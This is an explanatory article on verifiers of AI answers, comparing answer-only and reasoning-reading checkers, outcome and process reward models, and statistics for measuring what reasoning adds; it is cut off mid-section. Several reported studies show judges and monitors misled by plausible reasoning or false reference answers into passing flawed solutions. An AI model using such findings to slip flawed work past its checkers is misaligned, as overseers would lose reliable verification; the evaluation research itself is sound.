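# Checking AI answers with and without reading the model's reasoning

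## What a verifier is shown: the answer, its confidence and the reasoning

A verifier is a model or procedure that estimates whether another model's answer is correct. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several sampled answers, to withhold doubtful ones, and to supply the reward for further training. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers have to decide whether a verifier reads that reasoning or only the final answer.

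*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them, Cindy has a mathematics book and a science book that weigh 2 pounds each, a French book that weighs 4 pounds, an English book that weighs 3 pounds, and a history book twice as heavy as the English one. The task is to find their total weight, which is 17 pounds. A language model answered 13. It added the French and English books (4 + 3 = 7), calculated the weight of the history book (2 × 3 = 6), and added the two results (7 + 6 = 13). Each calculation is correct, but the model left out the mathematics and science books.

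An answer-only verifier sees the question and the number 13. Nothing about 13 looks odd, so the verifier more or less has to solve the problem itself to catch the error. A trace-reading verifier also sees the three steps (the reasoning trace), and could catch the error by checking the five books one by one. But it could also accept the answer because the steps are tidy and the arithmetic is correct. That seems to be roughly what happened when the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained scored 100 candidate solutions to this problem and ranked this one highest.

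### Levels of access

| The verifier sees | In the example | The task that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | The problem and "13" | Solve the problem, or judge whether 13 is plausible |
| The same, plus answer confidence | Also a number, say 0.4 | The same, with a hint of how sure the answering model was |
| The same, plus the reasoning trace | Also the three steps | Check the steps, or solve the problem with their help |
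| The same, plus a reference answer | Also "17" | Compare 13 with 17 |

Answer confidence is the probability that the answering model gives to its own final answer. It can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time), from the model's own statement, or from repeated sampling. For example, if 40 of 100 sampled solutions end in 13, the confidence in 13 is 0.4. Experiments often don't show the verifier this number. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), a model judges the same answers twice, once with only the question and answer and once with the reasoning as well. Any difference between the verdicts therefore comes from the reasoning, apart from some randomness in the judge's sampling. But the judge never sees the answering model's confidence, which might already provide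 part of what the reasoning would add.

A verifier given a reference answer, such as 17 for the problem about Cindy's books, only has to check whether the model's answer matches it, and can do so without reading the problem. All GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, could match them as exact strings. Free-text answers are harder to match, and Tu and colleagues used a separate language model to do it. Researchers use matching to get the labels for training and testing verifiers. In use, a verifier normally has no reference answer, because if one were available there would be little need for the verifier.

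The people who label reasoning steps often have more information than the verifier trained on their labels. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a full reference solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, showed theirs the correct final answer but withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem. At test time, the verifiers trained on those labels had neither the reference solution nor the correct answer.

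### Four kinds of text that go by the name of reasoning

Raw thinking is the text that a reasoning model generates before its reply. Open models print it between two markers, and it can be untidy. Tu and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, is asked when Toyota first came to the United States. Its raw thinking mentions exports in the 1950s, settles on 1958, then expresses doubt and notes that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. The model answers 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. A verifier that reads the raw thinking sees the correct date as well as the wrong one, along with the model's hesitation.

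The written solution is the worked answer meant for a reader, like the three lines about the books. In early work on verifiers, this was the only reasoning, and the answering model wrote it while working out its result. A current reasoning model writes its solution after it has finished thinking, so the solution can leave out the false starts.

Most developers who build on closed models cannot get the raw thinking, even if they ask for it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw thinking. Developers instead get a summary written by a different model, and on the newer Claude models they get it only if they request it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company also does not expose the raw reasoning tokens and returns a summary only on request. The "thought summaries" described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions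 of the raw text.

An example from Anthropic shows both a summary of the model's thinking and its reply to a question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary contains only three divisions and the result, 21, while the reply opens with a heading and explains Euclid's algorithm. The difference hardly matters on an easy problem, but on a hard one the summary, which a different model writes, might not show the verifier the step that went wrong.

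A model writes a justification afterwards, when someone gives it the question and the finished answer and asks why the answer is right. The justification can look exactly like a written solution, but it did not produce the answer, and a model can write one for 13 as well as for 17. People sometimes confuse these four texts with a fifth, the reasoning that a verifier writes before its verdict. That reasoning is part of the verifier's output, and it can exist whether or not the verifier has read the answering model's trace.

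### Outcome reward models, process reward models and judges

There are three kinds of verifiers that read the model's reasoning. Two of them are trained, and these are called "reward models" because developers can use their scores as the reward when training another model.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that mark final answers as right or wrong. It takes the question and the whole solution as input and outputs one probability that the solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the score at the solution's last token. In the example of Cindy's books, the ORM gives a single score after "13".

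A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each reasoning step. It scores every step and then combines the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that all the steps are correct. Others use the lowest score. With invented scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 for the three steps about the books, the product is about 0.09 and the minimum is 0.10. The low score also identifies the step where two books went missing.

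A language-model judge is a general language model that is prompted, without special training, to say whether an answer is correct. The prompt contains the question and the answer, with or without the trace, so a judge can work equally well as an answer-only or a trace-reading verifier. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also tests generative ORMs and PRMs, which write out a check before giving a final yes or no. These behave like judges but are trained on examples of such checks.

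The word "outcome" causes the most common confusion in this literature. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that outcome reward models (ORMs) "assess only the final answer", but explain in the body of the paper that an ORM takes the full chain of thought as input. The second description is accurate, since only the training label is limited to the final answer.

There is some evidence that ORMs use the steps. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed with human labels on the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. An early step can be sound in a solution that later goes wrong, which would lower the second figure by itself, but they saw a similar pattern when they looked at the last step alone. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally, and they warn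 that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to a right answer. Cobbe and colleagues were more doubtful about their own verifier. It stayed effective even when it was much smaller than the model whose solutions it scored, which they took as a sign that it may often rely on fairly coarse cues. A verifier can therefore have access to the trace without checking it thoroughly.

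Comparing an outcome reward model (ORM) with a process reward model (PRM) compares two kinds of label, because both models read the trace. The result helps show whether step labels are worth their cost, but not whether the verifier should read the trace at all. In the same papers, the answer-only competitor is usually majority voting, which samples many solutions and keeps the most frequent final answer. On a set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, Lightman and colleagues report 61.3% correct for majority voting, 63.8% for the ORM and 72.9% for the PRM. The nine-point gap between the two reward models comes from the labels and the training data. Only the 2.5-point gap between majority voting and the ORM has anything to do with reading the trace, and those two methods also differ in that the ORM is trained while majority voting only counts answers.

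In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier that helped a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues did similar work at about the same time. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of answer labels with step labels, and found that the two led to similar final-answer error rates on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 on the harder MATH problems, and the PRM, which was trained on step labels, did much better. They had about 800,000 step labels, while Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000, and they attributed the apparent conflict between the two results mainly to this difference in scale.

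### Why more information should never hurt, and does

An ideal verifier has the exact probability that an answer is correct given what it is shown, and it accepts or rejects the answer to maximize its average payoff. Let V(q, a) be the highest average payoff it can get from the question q and answer a, and V(q, a, r) the highest it can get when it is also shown the reasoning trace r. The verifier can always ignore r and apply any rule that uses only q and a, so V(q, a, r) ≥ V(q, a).

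Suppose a verifier gains 1 point for accepting a correct answer, loses 1 for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for rejecting an answer. It checks 100 answers that it can't tell apart without their reasoning traces, and 60 of them are correct, so accepting them all scores 20 points. If 30 of the traces contain a visible slip, and only 3 of those 30 answers are correct, a verifier that reads the traces can reject the 30 and accept the other 70. Of those 70, 57 are correct and 13 are wrong, so it scores 44. If the slips were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, the verifier would still accept all 100 and score 20.

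Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use an ideal agent of this kind as a benchmark for explanations of model predictions. They prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for such an agent, because it contains no information beyond those inputs and that prediction. This result covers a justification written afterwards from the question and answer, unless the model that writes it still has access to the original trace. In problems like Cindy's, the question alone determines the correct total, so an ideal verifier needs no trace, and a real verifier benefits from reading one only because its own abilities are limited.

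Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) study those limits in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In standard information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information as its plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can't use that information until the message is decrypted. Similarly, a reasoning trace or a justification can make information usable for a verifier that could not do the computation alone. This is why a justification may help a weak verifier even though it is useless to an ideal one. The evidence from people is discouraging, though. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

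Xu and colleagues also state the condition under which extra information stays harmless for a limited observer. They start from a family of prediction rules that the observer could use, for instance all the possible weight settings of one neural network. The usable information that an input X carries about an outcome Y is the amount by which X lowers the expected log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what turns out true) of the best rule in the family:

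I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the lowest loss without X, and H(Y | X) is the lowest loss with it. The difference is never negative if the family has a property called optional ignorance. This means that for any forecast a rule in the family can make, the family also has a rule that makes that forecast for every input. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to an input added to a baseline, as a reasoning trace is added to a question and answer.

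This guarantee covers only the best rule in the family, on average over all cases. A verifier trained on a limited number of examples may not be the best rule, and a richer family makes overfitting more likely. With a language-model judge, nobody has searched for the best rule. The same fixed model receives a longer prompt, and it may not ignore the parts that mislead it. Even the best rule can do worse on individual cases when shown more, because the per-item version of the measure, which appears in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), can be negative.

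Showing a verifier the reasoning can make it much less accurate. Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, of which 23.2% were correct. Its verdicts were right 58.2% of the time when it saw only the answers and 33.2% of the time when it also saw the reasoning, because it accepted 88.0% of the answers instead of 57.8%. Rejecting every answer would have been right 76.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, judged the same answers and was right 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it, so it did better than rejecting everything only when it saw the reasoning.

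## Choosing what counts as an error

A verifier can look for wrong answers or for faulty reasoning. These are different targets, because a model can reach a correct answer through a mistake, and it can reason well and still give a wrong answer. There are four combinations:

| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Adds the weights of all five of Cindy's books and gets 17 | Turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes |
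| **Wrong answer** | States the right rule for a grid puzzle, then fills in the grid wrongly | Leaves out two of the books and gets 13 |

The fraction example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In another example from the paper, a model calculates x = −5 instead of 5, but its answer is still correct because the question asks for |x|.

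The grid puzzle comes from ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models for both the rule and the grid in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as images, it gave the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but the correct grid in only 29.2%.

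It isn't always obvious how to classify a solution. All three calculations are correct in the one that ends in 13, so a labeller who checks only the arithmetic will find no faulty step, but one who checks whether each line is true of the problem will object to the last line, which gives 13 as the total weight. Sound reasoning can also seem to end in a wrong answer because the reference answer is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical.

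### How often the answer and the reasoning disagree

In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, one model attempted 160 ConceptARC tasks three times each, and another model judged only its reasoning. In 38% of the 480 attempts, either the answer was correct but the reasoning was flawed, or the answer was wrong but the reasoning showed sound understanding. This figure depends on the second model's judgments.

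Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand. When o3 received the grids as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern. The figure for people was about 7%, although roughly 19% of their rules could not be classified. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the rarest values and took the second smallest, which happened to give the correct grid. The researchers do not count such rules as incorrect, so the 27% would shrink if only false statements counted as errors.

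The rate also depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that answers and reasoning very rarely disagreed on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They disagreed much more often in pairwise judging, where a model writes a critique of two responses and picks the better one. The rate of right choices with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The researchers called a critique flawed if its main points didn't overlap enough with a human's, so some of these critiques may have been reasonable but different.

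They attribute the gap to the number of possible answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest. The share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is then

((1 − k)/m) / (k + (1 − k)/m)

If k is 0.6, this is 25% with two options but only 0.07% with 1,000.

Models don't guess at random, though. Mang and colleagues made a 4-billion-parameter model answer competition problems without any reasoning. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of the problems, and they suspect it had memorised many of them. They then selected 32 problems on which all of this model's correct answers had come from unsound reasoning, and gave them to stronger models. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 correct answers unsoundly, and o4-mini 12 of its 25. These rates are high because of how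 the researchers chose the problems, but they show that a low average rate of unsound reasoning in mathematics can hide much higher rates on particular problems.

The measured rate of flawed reasoning can depend as much on the definition of a flaw as on the task. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that 50–69% of the correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning, and even on the grade-school problems of GSM8K the average was 55.4%. The paper counts a solution as flawed if its reasoning score is below 0.8, which may include many solutions whose argument is basically fine.

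The percentage also depends on whether it is calculated from correct answers or from flawed solutions. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) used flawed solutions to questions about supplied documents. Of the solutions with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. They deliberately tested on solutions on which their automatic judges disagreed, so the usual rate could be quite different.

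### What happens when the verifier sees the reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues asked whether a reference answer makes a model better at checking reasoning, or only better at spotting wrong answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Each solution received one label for its final answer and another for its first false step. Physicists labelled 174 solutions, and two language models debated to produce labels for all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer and an error, and 24 had a correct answer but contained an error.

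Eight language models then acted as monitors, reading each solution and reporting whether it contained a false step and where. They did this once without the reference answer and once with it, the second time with a warning in the prompt that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of clean ones that it passes. Chance performance is 0.5. The mean rose from 0.637 without the reference answer to 0.796 with it. When the researchers presented the same answer as unverified, the mean was 0.712.

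The improvement in catching errors came entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where the monitors' average detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 correct answers with faulty reasoning, it fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. Without the reference answer, one monitor, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.528, barely better than chance. With it, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the solutions with wrong answers, close to the 99% flagged by the much stronger Claude Fable 5.

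A monitor can score well on this test without any reasoning. A rule that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the reference catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and passes all 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than the monitors' average. The reference answer also helped the monitors locate errors, though less than it helped them detect errors. They named the correct step in 26% of flawed solutions without it and in 38% with it.

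The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false reference answers without changing the solutions. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own answer as the known correct one. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true answer, and 39 points fewer than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously identified the exact first error without help. Monitors passed the solution in 2 of those cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one. Stronger monitors were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions without a reference answer but 19% with the false one.

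In the opposite experiment, the researchers took 50 clean solutions and presented another model's wrong answer as the correct one. The share of flagged solutions rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor identified a step in the middle of the reasoning as the error, although the labels showed no error there.

It is reasonable for a monitor to rely on a reference answer that it has been told is correct. In this set, every solution with a wrong answer contained an error, but only 24 of the 154 with correct answers did (16%), so a match with the reference is good evidence that a solution has no errors. But that evidence comes from the answer, so a test that supplies the reference will overstate how well the monitor can check the steps.

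The result for correct answers with faulty reasoning rests on only 24 solutions, and most of their errors were harmless. Eight were in exploratory work or were later repaired by the model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that did not affect the result. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One was for a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the mute reduces an amplitude, which is a different quantity.

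### Verifiers that work out the answer themselves

Withholding the reference answer may not be enough, because a strong verifier can solve the problem itself and compare answers. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 mathematics solutions whose reasoning the researchers had damaged while keeping the original answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3 without a reference answer, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

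The models caught between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of these flaws. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4%. The 195 people tested on easier problems graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly and solved 80.8% of the problems they were given, so the two tasks were about equally hard for them. A process reward model (PRM) with 7 billion parameters, trained on step labels, still caught only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, compared with 93.8% of those with wrong answers.

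To test whether the answer was the cause, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the final answer. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Changing only the models' internal representation of the answer had a similar effect. The answer clearly influences the verdict, but this experiment is harder to interpret than the one with false reference answers. The altered answer no longer follows from the steps, which gives the model a valid new reason to reject the solution.

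Some of the "flaws" are also debatable. In one circular solution, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which seems generous, though the solution does mention that 20 and its double make 60, a valid check of the answer. All the models had trouble with deleted steps, and people did little better than chance on them. The labelling rules that Yeadon and colleagues used don't count a missing derivation as an error, so a verifier that followed those rules perfectly would fail this part of the test.

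### Choosing between solutions with the same answer

An answer-only verifier cannot distinguish between solutions that give the same answer to the same question. Schumann and Riezler (2025) studied this case in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*. They sampled 32 solutions to each multiple-choice mathematics question from small Llama 3 models, kept those with the most common answer, and used different methods to pick one. The table gives the percentage of correct-answer picks that had sound reasoning.

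| Method of picking | 1B, AQuA | 1B, MATH | 1B, GSM8K | 8B, AQuA | 8B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.0 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 63.3 | 90.2 |
| Answer confidence | 57.5 | 48.5 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 |
| Shortest solution | 47.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | 67.3 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 95.7 |
| Best possible | 79.5 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |

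The ORM beat answer confidence by 3.7 to 16 points, even though it had learned only from labels on final answers. This fits Uesato and colleagues' earlier finding that an ORM's scores can track the quality of the steps.

The comparison somewhat favors the ORM. The researchers trained it on about 3 million solutions, while confidence needs no training, and in four of the six columns confidence did worse than picking the shortest solution. The ORM's input was the answering model's internal state at the end of the solution rather than the text itself, and that state could contain information that the text does not. A language model that had the correct answer labelled which reasoning was sound, although the researchers checked its judgements against human ones.

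### Fixing the target before labelling

What to count as an error depends on how the verdict will be used. A developer who wants to withhold wrong answers should label the answers and let a correct one pass even if the reasoning contains a mistake. Someone who will rely on the argument itself, for example in a proof, needs labels on the reasoning. So does a developer who uses the verdict as a training reward and doesn't want to reward lucky guesses.

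A good verifier can look bad if it is built to detect one kind of error and scored on another. In the physics data, a perfect detector of false steps would reject 24 of the 154 correct answers, a false-rejection rate of 16% when scored by answer labels. A perfect detector of wrong answers would miss 24 of the 107 flawed solutions, or 22%. Likewise, if a verifier rejects a correct answer because someone has corrupted its rationale, that is a mistake when the target is wrong answers and a success when the target is flawed reasoning.

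Labels on reasoning need written rules about omitted steps, false side remarks and mistakes that the model later repairs. They are also harder to agree on than labels on answers. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. If full reasoning labels are too expensive, it may help to adjust the answer labels. Schumann and Riezler gave less credit to correct answers on questions where the model seemed to be guessing, and the outcome reward model's (ORM's) picks improved by 0.5 to 2.7 points.

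If both the final answer and the steps matter, the verifier should answer two questions, "Is the final answer correct?" and "Is any step false, and if so, which is the first?", and be scored separately on each. Asking them in separate calls is probably safer, since the verdict on the answer can influence the verdict on the steps, but none of these experiments compared separate calls with a single call. For the question about steps, the test should withhold the reference answer and report results separately for solutions with correct answers. Another easy check is to supply a false reference answer and count how many verdicts on the same reasoning change.

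## Measuring what the reasoning adds

The gain from reading the reasoning trace is the change in a verifier's performance when it also sees the trace and everything else is held constant, which is hard to do.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. They kept the image, the question, the answer and its label fixed, and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The same design works for text. If the target is wrong final answers, the steps are:

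1. Sample the answers once, and save each one with its trace and its answer confidence.
2. Label each answer by matching it with the reference answer, and keep the reference answer out of the verifier's prompt.
3. Run the verifier on every answer without the trace and again with it. Use the same question, confidence figure, instructions and sampling settings in both conditions, or "arms".
4. Record the label and both verdicts for each answer, and both scores if the verifier gives scores.
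5. Compare the two verdicts answer by answer.

Both arms need the confidence figure because a trace often shows how sure the answering model was. In the Toyota example, the model's hesitation is a sign that the answer is doubtful, but its token probabilities might have shown the same with almost no extra computation. Cai and colleagues, like Tu and colleagues, left this figure out of both arms.

The same language-model judge can check answers with or without the reasoning traces, because only the prompt has to change. A verifier trained only with traces may do badly without them simply because the input is unfamiliar. A fair comparison of trained verifiers therefore needs two, trained from the same starting model on the same labelled answers, one with the traces and one without.

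### Error rates, discriminability and the acceptance criterion

The error-detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. In the following invented example, a verifier checks 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong.

| | Without the trace | With the trace |
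|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 200 | 120 | 90 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 800 | 80 | 40 |
| Error-detection rate | 60% | 45% |
| False-rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 85% |
| Discriminability (d') | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Acceptance criterion (c) | −0.51 | −0.89 |

Accuracy rises by a point because the verifier accepts 40 more correct answers and only 30 more wrong ones. But a developer who wants to withhold wrong answers now lets 110 through instead of 80.

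The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. Imagine that the verifier gives each answer a suspicion score and rejects it if the score is above a cut-off. The scores of the correct answers form a bell curve, and those of the wrong answers form a second curve of the same width, higher up the scale. A verifier can catch more errors because the curves are further apart or because its cut-off is lower, and two formulas separate these causes:

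d' = z(detection) − z(false rejection)

c = ½ [z(detection) + z(false rejection)]

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for a verifier that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is 0 when the verifier makes both kinds of error at the same rate, and negative when it leans towards accepting.

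Without the trace, d' is 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.535, and c is (0.253 − 1.282)/2 ≈ −0.51. With the trace, d' is −0.126 + 1.645 = 1.519, and c is (−0.126 − 1.645)/2 ≈ −0.89. The verifier is more lenient with the trace but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the verifier gives scores, the developer could have got roughly the same result without the trace by changing the cut-off.

This pattern also occurs in real judges. When Cai and colleagues added plausible explanations, the accuracy of Gemma 3-27B, an open Google model, rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the type of explanation, but its error-detection rate fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

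The formula for d' gives an infinite value if either rate is 0% or 100%, which often happens in small tests. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count. The formula also assumes that the two curves have the same width. If they don't, moving the cut-off can change d' even though the verifier's scores haven't changed.

AUROC avoids both problems, but it requires a score for every answer. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the equal-width assumption holds, the AUROC equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d'/√2. This gives an AUROC of about 0.86 in both arms of the 1,000-answer example.

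Other common measures mix discriminability with leniency. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting Youden's J, which is the error-detection rate minus the false-rejection rate. In the example, J falls from 0.50 to 0.40 although d' hardly changes. Balanced accuracy, which is (1 + J)/2, falls from 75% to 70%. The verifier does perform worse on these measures at those cut-offs, but that isn't evidence that it has become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

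Cai and colleagues also warn against two simpler measures, precision and the flip rate. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. A judge that rejects only two answers, both wrong, has 100% precision but misses nearly every error. The flip rate is the share of correct rejections that become acceptances when the judge sees the explanation. It is 50% whether a judge loses 40 of 80 correct rejections or 2 of 4.

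### How the share of correct answers distorts accuracy

If π is the share of answers that are correct, D the error-detection rate and F the false-rejection rate, then

accuracy = π(1 − F) + (1 − π)D

The ranking of the two verifiers can therefore reverse when the answering model gets better or the questions get easier. The table applies the rates from the example (60% and 10% without the trace, 45% and 5% with it) to different shares of correct answers.

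| Correct answers | Accuracy without the trace | Accuracy with the trace | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 50% |
| 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 80% |
| 94% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 94% |

Reading the trace seems to lower the score by five points in the first row and raise it by almost four in the last, where accepting every answer beats both verifiers. The last row is plausible. In one of the tests by Tu and colleagues, 94% of the answers to the GSM8K school problems were correct, and they note that a judge that accepts nearly everything can seem to improve on such a set. For MATH-500, they also built a set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, on which accepting everything scores only 50%.

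Published error rates can hide the same problem when they are calculated over all answers. Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as the proportion of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but their tables report it as a share of all answers. On GSM8K, the judge accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, but its reported overconfidence is only 5.2%, which is 26 out of all 500 answers.

### Intervals for paired results

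The totals in the 1,000-answer example don't show how many verdicts changed. Suppose that with the trace, the verifier accepted 40 wrong answers it had rejected before and rejected 10 it had accepted. Suppose it also accepted 50 correct answers it had rejected before and rejected 10 it had accepted. These changes would produce the same totals as in the example.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between the two arms for each item and then the standard error of those differences:

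SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

For the error-detection rate, n is 200. For each wrong answer, dᵢ is −1 if the verifier now accepts it, +1 if the verifier now rejects it, and 0 if the verdict is the same. The average, d̄, is −0.15 and the standard error (SE) is 0.034. The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

| Measure | Change with the trace | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detection rate | −15 points | −21.6 to −8.4 |
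| False-rejection rate | −5 points | −6.9 to −3.1 |
| Accuracy | +1 point | −1.1 to +3.1 |
| Discriminability (d') | −0.02 | −0.23 to +0.20 |
| Acceptance criterion (c) | −0.37 | −0.48 to −0.26 |

The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the drop in error detection and the shift in the criterion are unlikely to be. The interval for d' includes both a modest improvement and a modest loss. If the analyst ignored the pairing, the interval for the change in the error-detection rate would be almost 50% wider, running from −24.7 to −5.3.

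The intervals for d' and c are approximations. The bootstrap is easier to use in practice. It involves drawing a new set of answers at random from the original set, with replacement, recalculating both measures, and repeating this thousands of times. The two verdicts on each answer have to stay together, as Fiedler notes for comparisons of this kind.

Several answers to one question are not independent of each other, because the question may be easy or hard for the verifier each time. The standard error then has to add up the deviations within each question before squaring them:

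SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_q (Σ_i (d_iq − d̄))² ]

Here d_iq is the difference for answer i to question q. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

A verifier that samples its verdict adds its own noise. Miller suggests running it several times on each item and averaging the results. In his worked example, two runs reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs halve it. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) just to steady the results, since this can change the behaviour under test. For a verifier that gives its verdict immediately, the probability it assigns to the word "correct" can replace the repeated runs and also supplies the score needed for AUROC.

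Tests with more than two arms need extra care because one of the many comparisons may look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same result as the paired test when there are two arms. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that calculates paired differences, clustered errors and corrections for multiple comparisons from a table with one row per item. In a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after such a correction.

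### Four design faults

**The answer can leak into the trace.** Some experimenters hide the final answer to see how useful the reasoning is by itself. Fiedler did this with MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. A search pattern removed the letter from the last phrase of the form "the answer is C". The judge then saw the question and the rest of the response, and had to say whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Fiedler acknowledges that the answer may still be obvious, for example if the response also gave it earlier, but considers the procedure good enough because J was only 0.09 to 0.67.

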